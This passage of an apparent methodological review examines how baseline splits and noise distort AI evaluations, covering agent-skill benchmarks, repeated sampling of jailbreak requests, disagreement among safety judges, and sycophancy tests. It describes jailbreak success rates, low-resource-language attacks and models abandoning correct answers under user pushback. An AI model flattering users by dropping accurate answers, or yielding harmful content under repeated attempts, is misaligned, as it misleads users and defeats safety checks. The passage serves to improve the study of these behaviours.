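A cell can also fall by chance, and Zhang and Long used a label-shuffled null to estimate how often. They pooled the trials in each cell, randomly chose which ones to label "with skill" while keeping the number in each condition the same, and repeated the analysis. If skills do nothing, the labels are interchangeable, and the real result should look like a typical shuffled one.

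If the agent passed one of three trials in a cell without the skill and all three with it, there are 20 equally likely ways to pick three of the six trials as the no-skill group. In four of them, the no-skill group gets three passes, so the skill appears to lower the cell's pass rate by 67 points. In another four, the group gets both failures, so the skill appears to raise it by 67 points. The remaining 12 give a tie. The average effect is zero, as it should be, but a fifth of the shuffles show a large loss.

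Zhang and Long shuffled the labels 100,000 times to test each of the 83 tasks with data. After correction for multiple testing, 26 tasks showed a significant change, and all 26 had improved. Of the 17 tasks with an average loss, none had a p-value below 0.15. The largest average loss was 13.6 points, on an exam-scheduling task where three of 11 cells fell, one rose and seven tied. On a task about clustering images of Mars, the skill appeared to add 38 points in the first export and subtract 28 in the second, although its files were identical. With so few trials, the tests could easily miss moderate harm to a single task.

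Shuffling produced an average of 328 losing cells, nearly twice the 169 in the real logs, so the 169 losses alone are not evidence of harm. They also do not show that skills are harmless, because a mixture of many helpful skills and a few harmful ones could also produce fewer losses than shuffling does.

That comparison also calls for caution because shuffling turns a large intervention effect into noise. If an agent fails all three trials without a skill and passes all three with it, its behaviour may be perfectly repeatable, but half of the possible shuffles make the cell a loss. Under the null, skills have no effect in any cell. For someone asking whether the effect varies, a better comparison would be a null in which skills help every cell about equally.

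Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, used two kinds of shuffle for this reason. They trained five copies of a model that answers questions about images, changing only the random seed, and gave each copy 240 geometry problems 16 times. They measured the share of problems that a copy solved at least 10% of the time. Picking the best copy for each problem after seeing the results raised that share by 11.3 percentage points over the best single copy, as if the copies had specialised in different problems. When they randomly redistributed each problem's results among the copies, the gain still averaged 9.6 points.

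Their second shuffle also preserved each copy's total number of correct answers. It allows some copies to be better overall, by a constant amount in log-odds, but not to specialise. Neither test found significant specialisation (p = 0.074 and 0.063). When they chose the best copy using half the responses and scored it on the other half, the advantage shrank to 2.0 points. A small real advantage is possible, since in simulations the tests detected a true gap of about 5 points only half the time. For SkillsBench, an equivalent second shuffle would keep the average benefit of skills and test whether some cells benefit more than others.

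### Testing the same cells on fresh trials

Holding out trials is more direct because it estimates the effect instead of just testing whether it exists. Zhang and Long took the 1,202 cells with at least two trials per condition and randomly set aside one trial per condition in each cell. They grouped the cells using the remaining trials, measured the change on the held-out pairs, and averaged the results over 2,000 random splits.

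| Cells selected for | Average number per split | Change on the selecting trials | Change on held-out trials | 95% interval for held-out change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of at least 0.8 | 279 | −16.1 points | −0.5 points | −4.0 to +3.1 |
| Lower score with skills than without | 123 | −56.2 points | −9.9 points | −16.8 to −2.7 |

Setting one trial aside left at most two baseline trials for the grouping. Almost every cell in the first row must therefore have had a perfect baseline, so it could only stay level or fall. Nearly all of the apparent loss disappeared on fresh trials.

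Cells in the second row needed a good result without the skill and a worse one with it, so a cell could qualify through good luck in the first, bad luck in the second, or both. Most of their loss also disappeared on the held-out pairs, falling from 56.2 points to 9.9, but the remainder is clearly different from zero. On those pairs, 26% of these cells lost and 18% gained. The ratio of 9.9 to 56.2 does not mean that 18% of the apparent harm was real, because the group mixes cells with different effects. The skill may also not have caused all of the remaining loss. For example, a server fault that disrupted several with-skill trials of the same task could also have affected the held-out trial.

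Another experiment gives better evidence that skills can do harm. *Signal or Noise?* (2026) tested skills on web development tasks that the benchmark had already labelled easy, moderate or challenging. On easy tasks, skills lowered every model's score by 4.0 to 10.7 points, and every confidence interval excluded zero. The groups didn't depend on the tested models' results, so regression to the mean can't explain the fall. A ceiling effect can't explain it either. The lack of significant losses in SkillsBench therefore doesn't show that skills are safe in general.

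### A rule that profits from luck

If skills seem to hurt where the baseline is high, one response is to load them only where it is low. Zhang and Long tested a cutoff that loads the skill if the cell's baseline is below 0.8. They also trained random forests, which combine many small decision trees, to predict each cell's gain and its risk of a loss. The full versions of the forests used the baseline, the type of agent software and 15 features of the task and its skill files. A last rule chose whichever condition had scored higher.

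Evaluators usually test such a rule by replaying the logs. If the rule loads the skill, they record the logged score with the skill. Otherwise, they record the logged score without it. The next table compares each rule with always loading the skill, using the real logs, the logs with shuffled labels, and held-out trials.

| Rule | Replayed logs | Shuffled labels | Held-out trials (95% interval) |
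|---|---|---|---|
| Load if baseline is below 0.8 | +2.9 | +4.5 | +0.1 (−0.7 to +0.9) |
| Forest, largest predicted gain | +3.0 | +6.5 | 0.0 (−0.9 to +0.9) |
| Forest, avoiding risk of loss | +2.1 | +5.7 | −0.3 (−1.3 to +0.7) |
| Forest, baseline and software only | +0.7 | +5.5 | −1.2 (−2.5 to +0.1) |
| Whichever condition scored higher | +5.2 | +9.7 | −1.6 (−3.0 to −0.2) |

The cutoff gains 2.9 points on the replayed logs but only 0.1 on held-out trials. After shuffling, which removes any skill effect, it gains 4.5 points.

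Zhang and Long explain the false gain with an agent that passes a task 70% of the time, with or without the skill. The chance of three passes in three baseline trials is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34. When that happens, the rule leaves the skill out and the replay records a score of 1. Always loading the skill would have scored 0.7 on average. With one or two failures the baseline is at most 0.67, so the rule loads the skill and nothing changes. The average gain is

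0.34 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.10,

or about 10 points from an intervention that does nothing. A fresh no-skill trial would pass 70% of the time, and the gain would vanish. Running more baseline trials helps less than one might hope. With ten, the rule would leave the skill out after eight or more passes, and the replay would still show a gain of 5.6 points.

The forests have the same fault, though it is harder to see. The baseline score is one of their inputs. It is also subtracted from the with-skill score to give the gain they are trained to predict, and it becomes the recorded score whenever their prediction leads to the skill being left out. Zhang and Long used cross-validation, so no forest made a prediction for a cell it had been trained on. This didn't correct the fault, because within each cell the same lucky trials still affected both the decision and its score.

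The held-out result estimates what the cutoff is worth. In the same random splits, the cutoff gained 3.7 points on the trials used to decide and 0.1 on the others. The shuffled result shows that the evaluation can produce gains of this size by itself, but subtracting it from the replayed gain does not give a (negative) true effect of 1.6 points. Shuffling moves some of the successes obtained with skills into the no-skill condition, which raises the average baseline from 30% to roughly 39% and creates more lucky baselines from which the cutoff can gain.

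The rule of choosing the condition with the higher score looks best on the logs, but it is the only rule that does significantly worse than always loading the skill. It leaves the skill out when the two conditions tie, and the skill often helps in those cells on fresh trials.

### Rules tested on separate data

The threshold of 0.8 comes from *Beyond Gain* by Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), whose own method avoids the problem. They wanted to find skills that a model no longer needs, but objected to discarding a skill merely because it adds nothing, since a skill also adds nothing when the model fails both with and without it. Of the 705 unchanged cells in the SkillsBench logs, 193 had perfect scores in both conditions and 458 scored 0 in both.

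Wang and colleagues instead had a language model write a new task for each skill and measured how well the target model did on it without the skill. They retired the skill if the target model scored at least 0.8 and some other model did better with the skill than without it, which suggested that the task wasn't just easy. Because they used the new tasks to decide which skills to retire, a lucky benchmark trial couldn't have influenced the choice. They then deleted the retired skills from SkillsBench and ran the benchmark. Removing 18 skills this way made no detectable difference to the average score (the interval ran from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 2.7), while removing every skill lowered it by 19.1 points.

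In the separate tasks, the average score over three trials of the same task had a reliability of 0.90, but the reliability across two different tasks for the same skill was only 0.41. An evaluator who ran one task many times would know precisely how well the model did on that task, but still not know much about its skill in general.

Guo, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents*, had an agent learn when to load skills for logic and medical calculation questions from pairs of past results, one with the skill and one without. They then tested it on 160 new questions. With no past results, it never loaded a skill and got 81.9% right. With 12 pairs per skill, it loaded a skill for 26.3% of the questions and got 91.3% right. A language model that decided without past results was just as accurate but loaded a skill for 98.8% of the questions. Like Zhang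 and Long's held-out test, this gives no sign that selective loading makes an agent more accurate than loading a skill for almost every question. It does suggest that an agent can skip most of the loading without losing accuracy.

### What the loss detector detects

The full forest seemed good at predicting which cells would lose, with an AUC of 0.878. AUC is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen losing cell as riskier than a randomly chosen cell that didn't lose, counting ties as half, so guessing gives 0.5.

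Most of that score follows from the table of signs. All 169 losing cells have a baseline above 0. Of the other 1,252 cells, 823 have a baseline of 0 and 429 don't. A predictor that flags every cell with a non-zero baseline is therefore right in 823 of every 1,252 comparisons and ties in the rest:

(823 + 429/2) / 1,252 = 0.829.

It needs no information about the skill. Among the cells that could lose, the forest's AUC was only 0.65, and even this was inflated, because the features of the skill files are the same for every cell of a task and the forest could use them to recognise tasks from training. When Zhang and Long tested the forest on entirely new tasks, the AUC fell to 0.52. On shuffled labels, with no harmful skills to find, its AUC across all cells was still 0.847.

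Studying only the losing cells can also suggest a false explanation for the losses. In the second export, which recorded timeouts, agents ran out of time in 9.0% of trials with skills and 7.1% without, a ratio of 1.26. Among losing cells, the ratio was 2.3. A trial that times out usually fails, so a cell is more likely to be a losing one if its timeouts occurred with the skill rather than without it. An analyst who looked only at losing cells would therefore greatly overestimate how much skills contribute to timeouts.

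Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) selected their cases in a similar way in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*. They looked for tasks that an agent had failed with one skill but passed with no skill or a different one. After removing doubtful cases, they attributed 86 of the remaining 125 failures to skills that led the agent to do part of the task wrongly or leave it out. Some transcripts are persuasive, such as one in which the agent omitted a required setting that was also missing from the skill's example. But if an agent passes a task 70% of the time regardless of the skill, 21% of pairs of runs will show a failure with the skill and a pass without it. Counting the pairs with the opposite result would help to show how many of the failures to expect by chance.

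### Large gains with another explanation

New trials can rule out luck, but a repeatable gain can still be misinterpreted. Zhang and Long compared the instructions, grading code and skills for the SkillsBench tasks, and found three tasks in which the skill contained information that the grader relied on but the instructions omitted. One task is to find the distance from an earthquake to a plate boundary, with an allowed error of 0.01 km. The expected answer, 3,878.27 km, depends on a map projection that only the skill mentions, so the ordinary distance over the earth's surface, 3,552.98 km, is marked wrong.

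Average scores on these three tasks rose by 74.6 points with skills. The tasks make up 4% of the cells but 18% of the total gain, and without them the average gain falls from 18.7 to 16.1 points. Some of the improvement probably came from the skills telling the agent how its work would be marked. But the skills also contained ordinary guidance, and Zhang and Long didn't rerun the agents with corrected instructions to separate the two effects.

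The baseline condition also sometimes included skills. One widely used agent program came with 48 built-in skills. They appeared in 155 of the 184 with-skill prompts that the benchmark's maintainers examined, and in four of the six no-skill prompts.

### Limits of the reanalysis

The study is retrospective. Zhang and Long chose the thresholds and forest settings after seeing all the trials, including those they later held out. This should have favoured the rules, so it doesn't explain why they did no better than always loading skills, but a retrospective analysis can't replace a test on new data. The first export also excluded trials that timed out, while the second kept them, so differences between the exports can't be attributed to the models alone.

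The small number of trials limits every result. Each held-out score uses one trial per condition, and repeated splits add no new trials. The confidence intervals for the forests don't include the variation that would come from training them on different tasks. Both the shuffling and the held-out test assume that trials within a cell are independent, so a fault that affected several trials in one condition could bias the results in either direction.

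An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that a rule has no effect. For the simple cutoff, the held-out interval makes a gain of 2.9 points implausible but is compatible with a gain of 0.9 or a loss of 0.7. Zhang and Long didn't decide in advance how small an effect would count as none. They also allow that a rule based on separate measurements could work.

More trials would narrow these intervals, and they are affordable for at least some models. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) ran every SkillsBench task at least 16 times with one model, using both the original skills and versions revised over 30 rounds. The average pass rate was 39.9% with the original skills and 26.7% with the revised ones. The standard deviations of these averages across complete runs of the benchmark were 3.9 and 4.6 points, respectively.

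## Repeated sampling of the same prompts

The SkillsBench logs hold at most three trials per condition in each cell, too few to show how reliable one item's baseline is. Some safety researchers have sent the same request to a model dozens of times. Their data better show how much a label such as "refused at baseline" depends on which response someone recorded.

### Fifty requests, a hundred times each

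Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B 100 times each, unaltered and at a temperature of 0.8, the default in their software. In their main benchmark, they had collected one response to each of these requests, and none of three judging methods had counted any as a success. With 100 responses per request, a Qwen3 judge flagged at least one harmful response for half of the requests, a fine-tuned classifier for 80%, and keyword matching, which counts any response without a stock refusal phrase, for all 50. One of the researchers read the responses informally and put the figure at about 42%. Grouping the requests by their single baseline responses would have put all 50 in the refused group.

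Llama 2-7B is a small model from 2023, so little can be inferred about current systems from these percentages. They are also not per-trial rates. If every request had the same success rate p, a 50% chance of at least one success in 100 trials would mean 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.5, which gives a p of only 0.7%. That would fit the earlier result, since 50 single trials at 0.7% produce no successes about 70% of the time.

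The share of requests that succeed at least once also depends on how much success rates vary between requests. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models this variation with a Beta distribution. With Beta(0.05, 0.95), which has an average ASR of 5%, about 23% of requests would succeed at least once in 100 trials. If every request had an ASR of exactly 5%, more than 99% would.

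Repetition also gives the judge more chances to err. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, with independent errors, would count 39.5% of requests as successes after 50 responses each, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. After 100 responses each, it would count 63%. Such errors probably caused much of the keyword result, because the responses without refusal phrases included incoherent text. The informal reading mostly agreed with the Qwen3 judge, which suggests that the successes it counted were largely real, but the researchers didn't formally validate that judge.

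An attack can therefore appear effective just because it was given more trials than the baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated 160 unaltered requests 50 times each on the same small model, at a very high temperature, and 83% succeeded at least once. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 attacks. It counted a request as a success if any of about 50 attempts worked, but gave the unaltered requests only one attempt. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But an evaluator who allows one trial at baseline and 50 under an attack will see large gains among the requests refused at baseline, even if the attack does nothing.

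### The same average with different noise

Among the 100 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues sampled repeatedly, temperature changed the spread of the success rates much more than their average. The false effect in a baseline split depends on that spread. The next table compares two invented benchmarks with the same average. In both, each request gets one baseline trial, and the intervention does nothing.

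| | Consistent responses | Inconsistent responses |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of 20 requests | 96% | 60% |
| Success rate of the other 80 | 1% | 10% |
| Average ASR | 20% | 20% |
| Reliability of one trial | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Apparent change in requests refused at baseline | +2 points | +15 points |
| Apparent change in requests answered at baseline | −8 points | −60 points |

If the first column showed results at a low temperature and the second at a high one, an evaluator might report that the useless intervention interacts with temperature.

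Larsen found that labels become less reliable as the temperature rises. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label of a single response matched the majority label of five responses in 98.7% of cases at a temperature of 0, but in 90.3% at a temperature of 1. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses share a label. Unstable prompts were concentrated in a few subjects. Of the 112 copyright requests, 89% were unstable, while none of the 15 self-harm requests were. An evaluator who split each subject's prompts by their results in one baseline trial would find much more regression to the mean in copyright than in self-harm.

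Even a low rate of misclassification can distort a small subgroup. Across all temperatures, a single response disagreed with the majority for 7.5% of Llama's prompts, and only 5.9% of its responses complied fully. Misclassified prompts could therefore make up much of an "answered at baseline" group.

Responses can vary between runs even at temperature zero. When Zhang and colleagues reran their tests of encoded requests at that setting, only 12% to 58% of responses had identical text, because the other requests a computer processes at the same time can slightly alter its arithmetic. Between 1.0% and 4.3% of refusal verdicts changed. These changes nearly cancelled out in the averages, so a stable overall refusal rate is weak evidence that the individual verdicts are stable.

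The average failure rate sometimes changes with temperature. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, sampled each prompt 100 times and found that the failure rate rose from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at temperature 1. Broadwater concludes that testing with few samples substantially underestimates risk. This is true of the chance that a prompt will fail at least once in heavy use, but not of the average failure rate per response, which one response per prompt estimates without bias, though less precisely.

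### More generations per prompt

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes between noise due to resampling a model's answer to one question and noise due to the choice of questions. Only resampling noise affects the label on an individual question, so adding more questions to the benchmark doesn't make that label more reliable.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, used a simulation to decide how many responses to collect per prompt. They generated results for models whose safety depended on a single underlying trait, then checked how much of the variation one common pattern could explain. It explained 24% with one response per prompt, 73% with ten and over 85% with 30. Since the simulation included only one trait, the unexplained variation was almost all noise. The percentages depend on the simulated models and prompts,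 so they are only a rough guide to how quickly noise would shrink in tests of real models.

The researchers collected ten responses per prompt from each of 61 configurations of commercial models, using 315 harmful requests in each of ten languages, for a total of 1.9 million responses. The models include Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. This seems to be the nearest thing to public item-level data on frontier models, although many of the models are smaller or cheaper versions and newer models have since overtaken all of them. Other researchers could use these public data to calculate how reliable a single trial is for each model.

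Responses were least consistent in languages with little training text, such as Swahili and Javanese, and most consistent in English. English also had the highest overall rate of unsafe responses. Suppose that, for each language, an evaluator takes the requests that got one harmful answer and runs them again with a useless defence. Harmful answers will seem to fall most in the languages where responses are least consistent, and the evaluator may conclude that the defence works best there.

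Comparisons between models have the same weakness. In these data, models that Zhang, Patel and colleagues rated as safer tended to respond less consistently (r = 0.59), while Grok models failed more predictably.

### When the judge decides the group

Running more trials doesn't resolve a disagreement between judges about what counts as a success. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the largest disagreement was over a family of attacks using languages with little training text, which they tried with 50 requests to each of three models. Keyword matching counted 144 successes out of 150 (96.0%), while the Qwen3 judge counted four (2.7%). Switching from keyword matching to the Qwen3 judge would change at least 140 of the 150 verdicts from "answered" to "refused". The attack family ranked first of eight by keyword matching and last by the Qwen3 judge.

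The researchers read the 50 final responses from one of the models, Vicuna, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These responses contain no refusal phrase, but they also give no help. If an intervention made the model refuse these requests, keyword matching would show dozens fewer successful attacks, even though the model had given hardly any harmful answers before the intervention.

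Judges can disagree about particular responses as well as differ in overall strictness, so they may put the items in different orders. The fine-tuned classifier counted 62.7% of those translated attacks as successes, far more than the Qwen3 judge did. For a different attack, the Qwen3 judge counted 37.3% of cases as successes, and the classifier counted none of those. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) measures both kinds of disagreement on a safety benchmark from MLCommons. Differences in overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in ratings. Another 16.7% came from disagreement about particular responses, which changes the order of the items as well as the cutoff between groups.

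Two judges that agree on most responses can still disagree about which responses belong in a small group. Larsen had Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku label the same 35,005 responses, and they agreed on 89.1%, mostly refusals. The Llama judge labeled 1,955 responses as full compliance and the Claude judge labeled 2,915, but only 1,417 received that label from both, just under half of the Claude judge's total.

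Comparing judges with human labels can show which judge is more accurate. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* compares six judges on 330 responses that were not refusals, 73 of which people had labelled as successful jailbreaks. The judging prompt from the JailbreakBench benchmark agreed with the human labels on 85.5% of the responses, but only 64.7% of the responses it flagged as successes were labelled as successes by people. If an evaluator used it to form an "answered" group from similar responses, more than a third of the group would be misclassified. The best judge agreed with the human labels on 95.2% of the responses and wrongly flagged 3.9% of the failed attempts.

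Evaluators can change the groups by changing the judging prompt, even with the same judge model. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge responses from six models to 400 harmful requests. Different judging prompts shifted the rate of responses judged harmful by up to 24.2 points, and rewording a prompt without changing its substance shifted it by up to 20.1.

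Selecting extreme items also tends to select the ones that judges find hard. Zhang, Patel and colleagues estimated how much harder each request was for models to handle safely in another language than in English, beyond the general effect of that language. Judges disagreed about whether the response was safe in 17.7% of the 100 most extreme cases and 9.8% of the others. Disagreement was only weakly related to the estimates overall, so it doesn't explain most of them, but an evaluator who studied only the top 100 would be relying on unusually doubtful safety labels.

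### Testing for reliable change

Once each item has several trials, an evaluator can test whether its score has changed by more than noise would explain. Cacioli did this with the Reliable Change Index, a method from clinical psychology for judging whether a patient's improvement exceeds measurement error. The pre-registered study compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3 on the 2,000 exam questions. These questions test knowledge and reasoning, not safety, but the method would work the same way on refusals.

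For each version, the standard error of measurement is

SEM = SD × √(1 − R),

where SD is the standard deviation of the questions' scores and R is the reliability of those scores. The index divides a question's change in score by the combined error of the two versions:

RCI = (new score − old score) / √(SEM₁² + SEM₂²).

A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as reliable change. For the Llama pair, the combined error was 0.085, so a score had to move by more than 0.167. With ten trials per version, scores move in steps of 0.1, so the smallest reliable change is 0.2.

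Noise can't explain most of the change that Cacioli found, since regression to the mean should shift the rates of even extreme questions by about two points at most on average. Across the 952 questions Cacioli analysed for this pair, the average change, ignoring direction, was 31 points. Noise is greatest when a question's true rate is 50%, but even if all 952 questions had that rate, two sets of ten trials would have differed by only about 18 points on average. For the Qwen pair, the average change was 67 points.

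The index is much less trustworthy for individual questions because it applies one error figure to all of them. That figure is small mainly because models answered many questions the same way every time. Questions with rates near 50% are far noisier. If a question's true rate is 50% in both versions, its two scores will differ by at least 0.2 about half the time, and the index will count each of those differences as a reliable change. Cacioli acknowledges that noise varies with the score, but reports that using separate error figures for different levels of difficulty led to even more changes being counted as reliable, and so considers the single figure conservative. The single figure is not conservative for questions in the middle of the range.

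The Llama totals are also inconsistent. Cacioli reports 321 improvements and 270 deteriorations among the 952 analysed questions, but only 426 reliable changes across all 2,000. The Qwen totals are consistent.

The study also reports a permutation test, whose results are what one would expect if it randomly swapped each question's two scores between versions. Such a swap can turn a rise into a fall, but it doesn't alter how many questions changed. The test can therefore show whether rises outnumber falls, but not whether there is more change than noise would produce.

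### Directions that the scale allowed

In the Llama pair, no question with a baseline of 0.2 or less reliably deteriorated, and none with a baseline of 0.8 or more reliably improved. The bounds at 0 and 1 already make this unsurprising, and the requirement of a change of at least 0.2 makes it more so. Questions that started at 0 or 0.1 could not fall by 0.2, and those that started at 0.9 or 1 could not rise by 0.2, so only questions at exactly 0.2 or 0.8 could have been exceptions.

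So the changes are largely real, but their direction in these two groups was almost fixed in advance. Questions in the middle of the range could move either way, and Cacioli found many changes in both directions there.

### Questions left out at the floor and ceiling

Cacioli dropped the 1,048 questions at the floor or ceiling in both Llama versions, reasoning that nobody could detect a change in them. This assumes that such questions carry no information about the update. But Llama 3.1 had room to improve on any question that Llama 3 always got wrong, and if it also always got that question wrong, that is evidence that the update didn't help much with it.

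Restoring these questions lowers both rates substantially. Among analysed questions, 163 (36%) of those with low baselines improved and 105 (56%) of those with high baselines deteriorated. Llama 3 always failed 906 questions, so the full low-baseline group has at least 906 questions, and at most 163/906 = 18% of them improved. It always answered 524 questions correctly, so at most 105/524 = 20% of the full high-baseline group deteriorated. The apparent difference between the groups may therefore come mostly from how many unchanged questions the rule removed from each.

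Leaving such questions out would be reasonable if a score of 0 meant that a question was broken or impossible and no update could affect it. Cacioli reports the overall proportions with and without them, and on the full set, 79% of questions showed no reliable change.

### Differences between subjects

Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and better at law, while Qwen 3 did the reverse. Cacioli argues that regression does not depend on subject, so if it had caused all the changes, each subject would have moved in the same direction in both pairs.

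The argument is sound for sampling noise. Nobody chose the physics questions by how Llama 3 had scored on them, so good and bad luck should roughly cancel within the subject. A subject with a high baseline has more room to fall on a bounded scale, so for real changes the argument also assumes that the subjects had similar baselines, or at least that the same subjects were hard for both model families.

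Suppose an update gives a random fifth of all questions new success rates that average 40%, regardless of subject. A subject with an average of 50% will lose 0.2 × 10 = 2 points, and one with an average of 30% will gain 2. If one family starts at 50% in physics and 30% in law, its physics average will fall and its law average will rise. A family that starts with those averages swapped will show the opposite changes, even though neither subject caused them.

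Different questions may well have been hard for the two families. Among the 431 questions that Cacioli analysed for both pairs, the changes were almost unrelated (r = 0.11). If the same questions had been easy or hard for both families, the bounds alone would have pushed many of those changes in the same direction. A fairer test of whether Llama 3.1 got worse at physics in particular would compare physics and law questions with the same baseline, using one set of trials to match the questions and another to measure the change.

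## Sycophancy tests split by the first answer

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with a user even when doing so makes its answers less accurate. To test for it, evaluators usually ask questions with known answers, object to each reply, and count how often the model changes its answer. Many also divide the questions by whether the first answer was right, which is a baseline split with one trial per item.

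When a test groups questions by whether the model's first answer was right, any later change in accuracy must be a loss in the initially right group and a gain in the initially wrong group. This is true whether the model is deferring to the user, rechecking its work or answering partly at random.

### A model that ignores the user

Suppose a model answers every question correctly with probability 0.7, independently each time, whatever the user says. It gets about 70 of 100 questions right at first. After an objection, it answers all 100 again. About 21 of the 70 right answers become wrong, and about 21 of the 30 wrong answers become right. An evaluator would report that the model "caves" on 30% of its right answers and "corrects" 70% of its wrong ones, although the objection had no effect and the model still gets about 70 questions right.

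| Chance of a right answer on each draw | Right answers that become wrong | Wrong answers that become right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 30% | 70% |
| 90% | 10% | 90% |

A more accurate model of this kind seems harder to mislead and easier to correct. Sinha's *SycoBench-600* measures "correction selectivity", the ability to accept correct suggestions while resisting incorrect ones. If an evaluator calculated this as the correction rate minus the caving rate, the model with 70% accuracy would score 40 points without using any suggestions.

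Both rates also depend on how consistent the model is. If it always answered 50 of the questions correctly and had a 40% chance on each of the others, its average would still be 70%, but it would abandon 17% of its right answers and correct 40% of its wrong ones. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) examines how sycophancy emerges during training and focuses on how often models abandon right answers. Training that only made answers more consistent would lower that rate.

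### Progressive and regressive flips

In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on maths and medical questions. They challenged the models' answers with objections of four strengths, from a plain contradiction to one that also claimed expertise, gave a justification and cited an invented source. They call a change from a wrong answer to a right one progressive sycophancy, and a change from right to wrong regressive sycophancy. The models changed between right and wrong in 58.19% of samples. Progressive changes made up 43.52% of all samples and regressive changes 14.66%.

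Both figures are shares of all samples, so they don't show how often a right or wrong first answer changed. If half the samples began with a right answer, 29% of right answers and 87% of wrong ones changed. If 40% did, the rates would be 37% and 73%.

Independent re-answering would add equally to the progressive and regressive shares, as in the imaginary example, where each was 21%, so it can't explain why one is three times the other. It could still account for part of both, and the study didn't ask the models to answer again without an objection. *FIGS* (2026) criticizes the overall rate for a different reason, which is that it counts correcting a mistake after a valid challenge as sycophancy, along with yielding to pressure.

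The objections also differed with the first answer. Fanous and colleagues had the user argue for a wrong answer when the model's first answer was right, and for the right answer when it was wrong, so baseline correctness and the kind of pressure always changed together. The initially wrong answers might have changed more often because the models were less sure of them, or because the user was telling the truth. Reanalysis cannot separate these explanations because the data include no right answers followed by true claims, or wrong answers followed by false ones.

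Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested all four combinations. They put about 42,000 factual questions to 14 open-weight models, first alone and then with a right or wrong user suggestion worded in 21 ways. The next table gives average rates across models and topics.

| Answer to the question alone | Changed when the user suggested the right answer | Changed when the user suggested a wrong answer |
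|---|---|---|
| Right | 4.5% became wrong | 19.5% became wrong |
| Wrong | 52.8% became right | 9.6% became right |

A design like SycEval's would measure only the 19.5% and the 52.8%. The other two figures measure changes that following the user can't explain. These changes also aren't sampling noise, because Seo and colleagues had each model always choose its most likely next word, and repeated runs gave identical or nearly identical results. So changing the prompt must have altered some answers by itself.

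Comparisons within a row keep the questions the same. When its first answer was right, the model gave a wrong answer 15 percentage points more often after a wrong suggestion than after a right one. When its first answer was wrong, it gave a right answer 43 points more often after a right suggestion than after a wrong one. These differences are good evidence that suggestions influence the models. They don't show how much either suggestion changed the answers compared with a neutral prompt, because a right suggestion may also stop the model from abandoning a right answer.

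*Check My Work?* (Arvin, 2025) gives another rough measure of unrelated changes. Five OpenAI models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with and without a student mentioning possible answers. Depending on the model, 4.4% to 18.8% of answers switched to one the student had mentioned, and 1.7% to 2.8% switched to one the student hadn't.

### Two confounds in SycEval's prompts

Fanous and colleagues also found more sycophancy when the objection came before the model's answer (61.75%) than after it (56.52%). Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* that the two kinds of objection also differed in content. At the two weakest levels, the early objection included a rival answer, while the late one was only a claim that the model was wrong.

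Gupta and colleagues added a late objection that named an answer. They measured the follow rate, the share of final answers that matched what the user asserted. Naming an answer raised the follow rate by 14.1 to 49.5 points. When both objections named an answer, the follow rate was 14.3 to 33.1 points lower for the early objection than for the late one in three of the five model conditions tested. It was not lower in either test of Qwen3-4B.

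Results at different objection strengths support this explanation. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote free-form answers, adding a named answer raised the follow rate by 49.5 and 47.5 percentage points at the two weakest strengths. The effect fell to 5.9 and 4.3 points at the two strongest, where SycEval's late objection already named an answer. But Gupta and colleagues tested only small open-weight models, so their results can't show how much of the original gap came from naming an answer.

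The second confound is the position of an instruction telling the model how to format its answer. Moving this instruction from the objection to the original question raised caving by 19.0 points for Qwen2.5-3B and lowered it by 7.8 points for Qwen3-4B on the same 36 questions. The difference between the models was significant (p = 0.0059), but not after correcting for all 41 comparisons in the study. In SycEval's own free-form format, moving the instruction lowered Llama's follow rate by 5.1 points and had no detectable effect on Qwen3-4B. Most of Llama's change came from initially right answers, where caving fell from 54.7% to 42.8%.

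Gupta and colleagues recommend reporting progressive and regressive rates separately because the mix of initially right and wrong answers can change a pooled rate. For example, when a late objection named an answer, Qwen2.5-3B gave up 43.5% of its initially right answers and corrected 77.8% of its initially wrong ones. At those rates, the pooled rate would be 50% on a benchmark where 80% of its first answers were right and 71% on one where 20% were. Separate rates avoid this problem, but each still lacks a baseline for changes that would have happened anyway.

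### Replaying one answer with and without pushback

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, supply that baseline with a matched control. They tested eleven models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in about 760,000 replays. Each replay contains a question, an answer already given by the model, and a request to answer again. In the pressure condition, a line of pushback comes before the request. The control deletes that line and keeps everything else identical. The effect of the pushback is

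average over items of (share of answers changed with the line − share changed without it).

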